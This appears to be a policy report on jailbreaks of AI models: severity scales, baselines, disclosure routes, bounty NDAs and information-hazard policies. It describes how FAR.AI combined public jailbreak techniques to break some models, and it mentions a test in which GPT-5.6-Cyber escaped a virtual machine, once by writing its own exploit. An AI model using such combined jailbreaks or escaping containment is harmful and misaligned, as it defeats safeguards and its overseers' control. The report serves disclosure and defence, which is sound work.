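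If capability gain is above zero, Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level but never lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or because someone could combine it with another known weakness. This rule stops a developer from lowering a high level after scoring, though the developer could still set the individual scores too low.

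If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would probably have scored at or near zero for capability gain under either scheme, making the whole case CJS-0 or not much higher. Anthropic drew up its scale after arguing that the jailbreak was minor, so it isn't surprising that the scale supports its view. But a government could use the same scale to ask for evidence of the low score. In June, the two sides had no agreed way to do that.

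The companies that make the models wrote both scales, and the Forum's closely resembles Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's scale, though Anthropic is a founding member. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of what they find. Gleave heads FAR.AI, so he has often been on the researchers' side of these disputes. A shared scale would give researchers a common basis for arguing about severity, but it may not help much if the company under criticism decides the scores.

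### Public techniques and public capabilities

A jailbreak technique scores higher on the discoverability axis when it is public, because more attackers can use it. But if the capability it unlocks is already public, the jailbreak scores lower on the capability-gain axis, because attackers don't need it to get that capability.

For example, suppose a jailbreak gets a model to write a kind of malicious software that no existing tool can produce. While only one trusted researcher knows the technique, the jailbreak scores zero for discoverability in Anthropic's draft. If she posts it on a popular forum, it gets the maximum score, even though the model's abilities haven't changed. If someone then releases a free tool that writes the same software, the capability gain falls to zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

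Anthropic's test for a public technique is broader than the one in securities law because it doesn't require anyone to have distributed the technique. A technique that is "so easy to find that it might as well be public" gets the same score as a published one. This seems right for safety, since an attacker who can rediscover a technique in an afternoon doesn't need it to be published. Although the searcher here intends harm, the test also resembles the one patent courts use, which considers what a diligent searcher could find.

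Both scales measure attackers' options from the standpoint of someone already fairly skilled. Anthropic gives its highest score for capability gain to results that would help experts as well as novices. That makes sense for the most sophisticated attacks, but it could understate the severity of a jailbreak that lets thousands of beginners do what a few hundred experts already can. The number of attacks could rise sharply even though the experts would gain nothing. Ease of weaponization doesn't fully correct for this, because Anthropic uses it to measure skill with AI models rather than skill in breaking into computers.

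### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic's draft uses a real vulnerability, Log4Shell, to show how a baseline changes. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs used to record their activity. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021, and companies around the world hurried to patch their systems.

In the example, someone jailbreaks an AI model, which then finds Log4Shell. Two versions are set in December 2021, and for these Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw at the time. A third version is set today.

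| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbroken model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
| What attackers have without it | No known tool that can find the flaw | Public descriptions, and scanners that detect it |
| Capability gain | Above zero | Zero |
| Next step | Score the other three axes and add them up | Stop |
| Result | A more severe rating | CJS-0 |

The model behaves the same way in every version, and only the alternatives change. SB 53 would lead to the same result today because many ordinary websites describe Log4Shell, so a developer doesn't need to point to another AI model.

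The example also shows that marginal risk can differ from total danger. Log4Shell was probably most dangerous in the days after it became public, when attackers knew about it and many companies hadn't yet patched their systems. But a jailbreak that only revealed the flaw would have added almost nothing to that danger, because attackers could already read about it in the news. A low score for capability gain is a reason not to blame the jailbreak, but companies still need to patch the flaw.

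Anthropic built a similar moving baseline into Fable 5's safeguards. The classifiers are meant to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic treats requests to find vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already identify as lower-risk, and plans to allow many of them. When a competitor releases a better model, some requests could therefore move from blocked to lower-risk, even though Fable 5 hasn't changed.

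Defenders also need to find flaws in their own software. A company would gain little from a rule that stopped its programmers from finding a vulnerability that any attacker could already find with an AI model.

### Scattered facts and a finished plan

The baseline argument is weakest when the information is public only in pieces. Suppose forty papers each describe one step of a dangerous procedure, and an expert would need three months to find them, discard the wrong ones and put the rest in order. A model that does this in an hour reveals no new facts, but it saves the expert nearly all the work. It may also make the procedure possible for someone who could never have done that work.

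A US court faced this problem in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government argued that public information could still become dangerous when someone combined it. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication, partly because he thought the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

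The danger of compilation was only part of the case, because the judge also believed that some of the article's important ideas were not public at all. Another newspaper published similar information that September, so a ban on Morland's article no longer protected much, and the government dropped the case before a final ruling.

Ten years later, the US Supreme Court considered compiled information in a privacy case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked for a man's FBI rap sheet, a summary of his arrests, charges and convictions. Many of the events on a rap sheet also appear in public records at courthouses and police stations. The court still let the FBI withhold the summary, because a single file that contains all the records is not equivalent to records that someone would have to hunt for all over the country. Lawyers call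 the protection that comes from records being hard to gather "practical obscurity".

The same reasoning applies to AI models, which are very good at finding and combining scattered material. It also helps clarify SB 53's requirement that the public source be in "a substantially similar form". Forty papers may contain the same facts as a finished plan, but their form is very different, so a developer would struggle to rely on them. A developer could more easily rely on a single web page containing the whole plan.

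Practical obscurity shrinks as search improves. Before web search, a stranger might have needed weeks to collect records that now take minutes to find. If every public model can combine forty papers into a plan in an hour, a new model that does it in fifty minutes adds hardly anything to a baseline that includes those public models. SB 53 would still treat the plan as a risk, because it doesn't count other foundation models and so would compare the plan with the papers.

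### How small releases raise the baseline

A baseline that includes recent models can also hide a large change that happens in small steps. Suppose companies agree to release a model only if it helps attackers at most 5% more than the best model already available. Each new release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every model uses the full allowance, the help available to attackers grows like this:

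| Releases so far | Help to attackers, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 times |
| 5 | 1.28 times |
| 15 | 2.08 times |
| 30 | 4.32 times |

Every release passes the test without any company cheating, but after thirty releases attackers have more than four times as much help as they had at the start.

A company's own releases can also raise the baseline for judging its later models. Five of the eight models in Anthropic's comparison were its own. Attackers could use those models, so this doesn't make the comparison wrong. But Anthropic's earlier releases helped make the Fable 5 jailbreak look minor, and Fable 5 can now do the same for jailbreaks of later models.

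A moving baseline can also benefit the company that releases second. If two companies have equally dangerous unreleased models, neither can claim that the capability is already available. As soon as one releases its model, the other can. Each could then have a model on the market that it would have held back if it had been the only developer.

One remedy is to also compare every model with the tools people had on a fixed date, such as January 2026. In the example above, the second release would already be 10.25% above the starting point, so reviewers would notice the growth early. But a fixed baseline gradually becomes outdated as attackers' capabilities change. By 2030, a model could look very dangerous compared with the tools of January 2026 and still add nothing to what everybody already has.

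The two comparisons are useful for different decisions. A company that has just received a jailbreak report needs to know whether the jailbreak gives attackers something they lack today, so a moving baseline is suitable. A government that wants to know whether AI is making cyberattacks easier over the years needs a fixed one. The Forum's scale doesn't measure that, because its baseline moves as models improve. Tom's Hardware points out that a score of zero in 2026 is unlikely to mean the same as a score of zero in 2028.

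If the baseline includes hosted models, it can fall as well as rise. Now that FAR.AI has published its results, xAI and Google could strengthen their safeguards, making some of what a jailbroken Grok or Gemini provided harder to get. A jailbreak that scored zero because Grok could do the same thing might then deserve a higher score. Developers would have to keep rechecking old ratings, especially when a competitor fixes or retires a model. Open-weight models are a more lasting part of the baseline because nobody can recall them.

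## When is a jailbreak or exploit public, and when should it be published?

Jailbreaks, like software flaws, become more dangerous as more attackers learn about them, and that knowledge usually spreads in stages. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser. At first only she knows about it. She tells the vendor (the company that makes the browser), which may tell other companies that use the same faulty code. The vendor then releases a fix with a brief description of the problem. Later, someone may publish code that exploits the flaw, and attackers may use it against people who haven't installed the fix.

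| Who knows what | What software security records | Nearest equivalent for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finder knows | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| The vendor knows | A private report | A private report, if the vendor accepts them |
| Other affected vendors know | A shared case under embargo | Often no formal process |
| The public knows the outline | A vendor's advisory and usually a CVE entry | A sentence in a model's documentation, or a test score |
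| The public has a working method | A public proof of concept | A prompt or set of instructions posted online |
| Attackers are using it | A notice that attackers have exploited the flaw | A security firm's report of misuse |

An advisory describes a flaw and how to fix it. The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each flaw a public ID so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. A proof of concept is code that shows how to exploit the flaw.

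Calling a jailbreak "public" can mean that everyone knows it exists or that anyone can copy it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within hours. Readers of the documentation learned that the jailbreak existed, but not how to use it.

The stages don't always come in this order. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Updates Everything* mentions that attackers had exploited a flaw, CVE-2025-43300, before Apple released new operating systems that patched it. Criminals may also share a jailbreak before the vendor hears of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports that someone posted a jailbreak tutorial on a Russian-language forum on 31 March 2026, and that by 21 June he was advertising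 a hacking tool based on it.

Public records such as published exploits and CVE entries can also understate what attackers can do. In August 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits described a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber had to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates a program from the real one. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the model escaped three times. In one escape, it wrote its own exploit for a flaw that had no public one. Another escape relied partly on a flaw that developers had fixed openly without giving it a CVE ID.

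### How software vendors coordinate a fix

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It practises coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately so that vendors can fix it before anyone publishes the details. A typical case goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor or to CERT/CC.
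2. CERT/CC reviews the report and contacts the other vendors whose products have the flaw.
3. Those involved agree on an embargo, a period during which they keep the details private. It has traditionally lasted a few months.
4. The vendors release their fixes, and CERT/CC publishes an advisory.
5. The finder may publish too.

An embargo temporarily restricts further sharing of a finding, but the finder can still tell other affected companies in private, so a vendor can't use it to keep the finding secret permanently. CERT/CC manages its cases on a platform called VINCE, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA also uses as its main disclosure tool, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

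Vendors usually prefer to say nothing until a fix is ready. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026) states that the company doesn't confirm a security issue until it has investigated and patches are available. A finder may want more flexibility. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, which covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, the company may publish details sooner if they are already public or if publishing them would help defenders stop attacks in progress. It may wait longer if the fix is unusually hard to install or the flaw affects unusually many systems.

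Governments may also learn of a flaw before the public does. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required reports on vulnerabilities and incidents, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days, according to the July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). These reports go to authorities, so they don't make a flaw public.

AI is straining this system. The same July issue reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found 6,202 apparently serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that about nine in ten of those checked so far were real. Participants at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said the growing number of reports was adding work at every step, from checking flaws to fixing them. If volunteers who maintain a project receive fifty reports at once, an embargo of a few months may end before they have fixed all the flaws.

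### Why jailbreaks fit this system poorly

A single jailbreak may work on many companies' models. An entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2026), records one that worked on models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. If the finder had told only Google, the other five companies would not have been warned. CERT/CC deals with a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty component. Those vendors can often install the same patch, whereas each AI developer has to adjust its own model or filters.

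It is also hard to tell when a developer has fixed a jailbreak. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code. But a model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and CNAS points out that no model applies those lessons perfectly to every new request. The developer might block the exact prompt in a report but miss a slight variation. An embargo that lasts "until the fix" could therefore end too soon or never.

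Software fixes can be incomplete in the same way. PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026) describes how the maintainers of the Ruby programming language blocked enough parts of a published exploit to stop it from working. The researcher who had published it then built a new exploit from the parts they had not blocked.

The timing of publication is hardest to decide for models with downloadable weights, because no fix will reach every copy and so there is no obvious date for an embargo to end. But skilled users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway, so a jailbreak may not give them much. It could matter more to businesses that run the model as a hosted service and rely on its safeguards.

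A developer can protect all users of a hosted model at once by updating the filters on its own servers. When a browser vendor releases a patch, millions of people may take weeks to install it, and a published exploit will still work on their computers until they do. If a hosted model's new filter also stops close variations of a jailbreak prompt, publishing the old prompt afterwards is less dangerous than publishing a browser exploit on the day of the patch.

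### Where a finder could report a jailbreak in 2026

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, surveyed the available routes for disclosing jailbreaks in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026).

| Route | Who can report | Can the finder publish? | Can the finder tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
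| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Only with the company's consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA | Yes, after coordinating the timing with Anthropic | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Their flaw-reporting programmes, where they exist, exclude jailbreaks | No programme agreement prevents it | No programme agreement prevents it |

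The bounties pay people for finding jailbreaks, but their confidentiality terms are broad. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's permission, even after they have been fixed. Someone who wins a bounty may therefore be unable to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

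Anthropic's cyber programme is much closer to CERT/CC's approach, though it pays nothing and covers only one kind of jailbreak in one model. It runs on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports from security researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because the government had just forced Fable 5 offline. That is plausible, since chemical and biological jailbreaks are at least as dangerous and still come under an NDA.

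People who find jailbreaks in other companies' models may struggle to report them. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google offers a "thumbs-down" button and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither has a place to explain how the jailbreak works, which Google would need to know to fix it.

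A new tool called FLARE-AI could eventually solve part of this problem. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released it in July 2026 so that a finder can send one report to several organisations. They had examined 12 existing reporting systems, and they complain in their paper, *FLARE-AI*, that people acting in good faith end up filling in many different forms. A report can also go into VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC and the university's AI security team can then review it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue CVE IDs.

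FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when its creators described it in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Someone who found a chemical-weapons jailbreak could use it to write a good report, but couldn't assume that the right company would receive it.

### Reasons for secrecy, and two proposals

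Developers have good reason to want some secrecy, because an attacker who sees a working jailbreak before it is fixed can use it straight away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. They also report Google's view that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. They reply to Google that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

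Each claim could be true of some jailbreaks. But the company benefits from knowing about a problem even if the fix takes years, so Google's point is a better argument against promising quick fixes than against accepting reports.

Developers may also have less admirable reasons. A company that boasts of its safeguards won't want to announce that someone has bypassed them. It may also fear a lawsuit, because a written record of a known risk could help prove negligence. These motives might explain why some NDAs last after the flaw is fixed, but they don't justify it.

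Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to immediately change their NDAs and how they handle reports. NDAs would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers. Developers would accept reports all year and publish the standards they use to grade them, ideally with an independent expert to hear appeals.

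For the longer term, they propose an independent organisation modelled on CERT/CC. It would grade each jailbreak and notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how long each model took to fix.

CNAS would give the main role to the US government. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and authorise public disclosure. They would judge severity partly by "diffusion", or how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The scale starts with a jailbreak that only one expert team has, then rises to methods shared among less skilled groups, a published technique and finally a published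 ready-made prompt. This is more useful than a choice between public and secret, because a beginner may be able to copy a prompt but not apply a general technique.

The two plans differ most on who controls publication. The independent organisation's embargo would eventually end, whereas CNAS sets no deadline for the government's decision. Officials may know about threats that a researcher doesn't, so they could have good reason to delay publication. But without a deadline, they could keep a finding secret for as long as an NDA could. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, which may make some researchers doubt that it always wants flaws fixed quickly.

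### What three finders published

On 6 August 2025, a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, announced on X that he had jailbroken GPT-OSS, OpenAI's new open-weight models. The post, quoted in Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), listed a drug, a firebomb, a nerve agent and malware, but its text did not describe the method. OpenAI had just launched a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in the models, but Pliny announced his jailbreak publicly instead of submitting it privately.

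Anyone who read Pliny's announcement learned that GPT-OSS's safeguards had apparently failed, which is useful for a business planning to rely on them. A private report could have helped OpenAI with its next model, but OpenAI couldn't have repaired the copies already downloaded. So Pliny's announcement did less harm by coming before a fix than a similar announcement about a hosted model would have.

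In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 15 automated conversations and counted four jailbreaks. He published the results and the general type of approach, but withheld the successful prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks. Researchers can ask him for the prompts. He did not notify any of the three companies, because the approaches were already widely known and he had found no new technical flaw.

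His reasoning supports publishing the general approach, but it is a weak reason not to notify anyone. A company may know that a type of jailbreak exists without knowing that a particular prompt still works on its current model. If the prompts were dangerous enough to keep from the public, they would probably have been useful to the companies. Withholding them also gave limited protection, because the paper lists the model that wrote them among the materials released, and someone with the right hardware could use it to produce new ones.

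MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, was much more cautious about what it published from its tests of eight open-weight models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from about 11% to about 19%. They sorted their materials into three groups:

- **Public:** an overall grade for each model, results for each type of harm and each category of attack averaged across models, and the rules for scoring answers.
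- **Open to authorised auditors and trusted researchers:** the attack prompts and code, the models' answers, and the full scoring records.
- **Not yet published:** how each model performed on each type of harm.

Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. They considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, and whether attackers mainly lacked information or physical materials. They scrutinised weapons of mass destruction particularly closely because the need for specialised knowledge is a major obstacle to making them.

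They also had reasons besides danger for withholding material. Developers who could see the test prompts might train their models to pass the test without making them safer in general. MLCommons also held back the detailed scores because it couldn't yet attach reliable margins of error. It expects to publish individual models' scores on child sexual exploitation later, because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such exploitation.

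Because of this caution, most outsiders can't check the results. So far, one MLCommons member organisation has reviewed how the attacks were carried out. JailbreakBench, an older benchmark, instead requires people who submit attacks to release them openly.

### Is an untried combination of public techniques public?

FAR.AI built all the attacks in its July 2026 test of four leading models from techniques already documented publicly. Some of these came from forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI wrote software to combine the 60-odd techniques, then tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had helped design on each model. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks.

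The table shows how many of these combinations were universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

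If nobody had tried one of the combinations that worked on Grok, its parts would all have been public, but nobody would have known that they worked together. Under patent law, an invention that combines known parts is new if no earlier source describes the whole combination, but the inventor still can't patent it if the combination would have been obvious to a skilled person.

Whether a jailbreak counts as public should depend more on how much effort it takes to find than on how obvious it is. Sixty techniques can form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three, so most combinations are probably untested. But about one in 16 of the random combinations broke Grok's safeguards, and 77% of the expert-guided ones did. An attacker with FAR.AI's software would have found a working combination almost at once, so for that attacker, jailbreaks of Grok were practically public in July, even if no one had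 written them down.

The same public techniques gave no such access to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If some combination of them works on Fable 5, it is still secret in practice, because someone would have to find it. Publishing a working combination would therefore save an attacker a great deal of work on a well-defended model, but very little on Grok.

The $58 figure makes the attack look somewhat easier than it is, because it applies to an attacker who already has software like FAR.AI's, which a beginner couldn't easily build. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and aren't market prices. However, the figures are based on a low-effort attacker, and an expert who learned from each attempt could probably find many more jailbreaks.

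FAR.AI gave all the companies its full findings in confidence before publishing, and removed details from the public report that could have helped attackers. It still disclosed which models were easiest to break. Disclosing this could send some attackers to Grok, but it also lets customers compare safeguards and puts pressure on the companies that did badly. The trade-off seems reasonable here. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known type that other developers already defend against, so SpaceXAI and Google could act on the results without waiting for new research.

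### Publish now or wait?

Early publication can force a slow vendor to act. It also warns people who depend on the safeguards, such as a school that has given its pupils a chatbot. The case for early publication is strongest when attackers are already using the jailbreak, the vendor has ignored a private report, or users can protect themselves by switching to another model.

The case for delaying publication is that attackers can use a published method before anyone blocks it. Delay makes most sense when few people know the method, the vendor is working on a fix and the possible harm is severe. It is also wise if the jailbreak probably works on other companies' models and nobody has told those companies yet.

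If no fix is possible, as with weights that people have already downloaded, waiting for one gains nothing, so a finder may as well warn people now. But any harm from publishing the method could also be permanent. The finder can publish everything about a jailbreak that produces rude jokes, but should publish only the warning if the jailbreak gives real help with a biological weapon.

People who find a jailbreak or exploit can often publish an outline of it and keep the method private. Announcing that a model has a serious jailbreak can warn most of the people that full disclosure would, and put much of the same pressure on the developer. This approach works less well if the outline makes the method easy to rediscover, which becomes more likely as attackers get better AI models to help them.

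Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets five companies' hosted models to help with a biological weapon. She tells all five and gives them 90 days. Three block it within a month, one asks for another 30 days and one never replies. Publishing the method on day 90 would endanger the public to punish two companies. She could instead grant the extension if the fourth company shows her it is making progress, and announce that the fifth company's model has a serious unfixed jailbreak. The announcement might attract attackers, but if she said nothing, the fifth company's customers would be unaware of the problem and the company would have little reason to act. Even if all five eventually block the jailbreak, she should probably keep the exact prompts private, since a small change might make them work again.

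## How do information-hazard policies separate publishing from private sharing?

A researcher who tells five AI companies about a jailbreak has shared it without publishing it, as long as the companies don't pass it on. Even if the researcher marks the email "confidential", an engineer who receives it may not know whether she can show it to a contractor, warn a customer or mention it to a friend at another company. Organisations that handle dangerous information write policies to answer these questions in advance.

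A policy of this kind has to settle four things:

1. who decides how sensitive an item is;
2. who may receive it;
3. whether recipients may pass it on;
4. when someone reconsiders its status.

Timing gets the least attention, although information can become more or less dangerous over time. A dangerous jailbreak may stop working within months because developers block it, while an idea that looked harmless may prove dangerous years later.

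### Coloured labels for security teams

Computer security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify how far recipients may share information. FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams, publishes the current version as *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people in a meeting |
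| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through channels that the public can see |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label and may add further restrictions. A recipient who wants to share the information more widely must get the sender's explicit permission.

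AMBER lets recipients share a report with their clients so that the clients can protect themselves. A firm that guards hospital networks, for example, could warn those hospitals about an attack. But the standard defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services, so an AI company that received an AMBER report about a jailbreak probably couldn't use it to warn a school that only uses its chatbot.

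Recipients can share GREEN information within their community, which may include every cybersecurity practitioner in a country. Tens of thousands of people could have a GREEN report without anyone having published it. With that many readers, an attacker may have seen it too.

Labels under the standard don't expire, so a report marked AMBER stays AMBER until the sender changes it, even if newspapers have since described the flaw. FIRST says the protocol is "not a formal classification scheme" and isn't meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. A public body might therefore have to release an email marked RED if someone requested it and no legal exemption applied.

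### Research that stays private by default

Someone who uses a traffic-light label has usually already decided to share something. A research organisation must also decide what to do with ideas that nobody outside it has seen.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results internal. Under this policy, which *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) calls "nondisclosed-by-default", MIRI releases a result only if someone explicitly decides to, usually because they expect a specific benefit for safety.

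MIRI's main worry was that safety research might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which results would do so. It gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. This makes computers more reliable but no faster, and a result like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering machine-learning methods that can. MIRI thought its own work might turn out like either, so it preferred to wait to publish, possibly for a very long time.

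Some of MIRI's reasons for keeping research private had little to do with danger. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders takes time, and researchers who expect to publish may avoid a line of thought until they have considered where it could lead. MIRI tried closed retreats where everyone knew the ideas would stay private, and researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. This suggests that secrecy made them less inhibited, but not that it made their ideas better.

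MIRI didn't specify in the announcement who decides on a release or when anyone will review old results. It kept the option of sharing some findings with other closed safety groups and releasing other findings to the public.

Conjecture, an AI company in London, wrote a much more detailed policy in 2022, the *Internal Infohazard Policy*. Under this policy, every project is secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to particular groups, such as all of Conjecture or the staff of another safety organisation. Each secret or private project has a document that lists who has access. A coordinator, initially the chief executive, Connor Leahy, knows about all of them.

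The rules make it much easier to start a secret than to end one:

| Change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| A new project becomes secret | Anyone may ask, and the coordinator accepts unless he can show that the case is complicated |
| Secret to private | Every project member and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every project member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Private or public to secret | The coordinator, and usually the project leader, after the proposer makes the case |

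Conjecture had not yet confirmed who the trusted outsiders would be when it posted the policy.

Conjecture staff may tell colleagues only that they work on secret projects. If someone asks directly, they should admit that a policy prevents them from answering and explain why it exists. The policy can also cover techniques that are already public. If Conjecture used a published method to train models faster, staff would have to hide the company's interest in it, because revealing that interest could draw other people's attention to the method, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard.

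The company planned to review the policy every quarter and check that the access lists were up to date. However, it didn't require reviewers to ask whether old secrets still needed protection. A project's status changes only if someone proposes a change.

### Papers with parts missing

Conferences and journals face the same choice later, when an author has written a paper and wants to publish it. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, recommends two separate reviews. Ordinary peer reviewers would judge whether the work is good and whether its authors have thought seriously about the consequences. If they flagged a good paper as risky, experts from several fields would look for a safer way to publish it.

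Those experts could remove some details, release the work in stages or give the code only to vetted people. They shouldn't rely solely on the risks authors describe, because that would give authors a reason to hide the worst ones. A frank discussion of misuse could also guide criminals, in which case the authors could show it to the reviewers and cut it from the published version.

The recommendations leave two of the four decisions open: whether vetted people may pass the code on, and when a conference should reconsider a redaction. The first gap could defeat the purpose of vetting, because a single vetted recipient who is free to share the code can post it publicly.

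### Warnings between rival companies

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the jailbreak severity scale, runs a private channel between competitors. In March 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about three subjects:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks;
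- threats, such as hackers who try to gain access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Before the agreement, the Forum had helped to alert researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks. Private channels are useful even for public information, because a rival's safety team may not notice a publication or realise that it affects their model.

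Unlike the traffic-light labels, the agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. They can use it for nine purposes, including improving safeguards, testing safety and planning for incidents. If Google told Meta about a jailbreak that worked on both companies' models, Meta could use it to train its filters but not to write an advertisement about Google's weaknesses.

A limit on use is harder to enforce than a limit on sharing. Suppose a report on a dangerous capability also contains a hint about how the model acquired it. An engineer at another company may read the report to design a safety test and remember the hint a year later while training a new model. Nobody could easily prove that she had used it, and she might not realise it herself.

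In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their models' security. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biological and cyber questions that could have good or harmful purposes. These signs are encouraging, but they come from the Forum itself, which gave no figures and identified no specific attack that the sharing prevented.

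The Forum wants to try sharing with AI companies that aren't members, and to distribute tools that are "too sensitive to release publicly". A warning sent only to current members would miss important companies such as Mistral and SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests.

| Policy | Who classifies | Who may receive | May recipients pass it on? | When does the status change? |
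|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | MIRI, though it named no particular person | MIRI staff, unless it decides otherwise | Not without a decision to release | No fixed date |
| Conjecture | The coordinator and the project leader | Named people or groups | Only to people or groups on the list | When someone proposes it |
| Partnership on AI | A separate review panel | Readers of a redacted paper, or vetted people | Not specified | Not specified |
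| Traffic Light Protocol | The sender | Depends on the label | Within the label's limits | When the sender changes it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Apparently the company that shares, within the agreed subjects | Member firms | Not outside the membership | No published rule |

### One optimist is enough

All these policies rely on the people who hold a secret to follow the same rules. But several groups often make the same discovery independently, and each decides for itself whether to publish.

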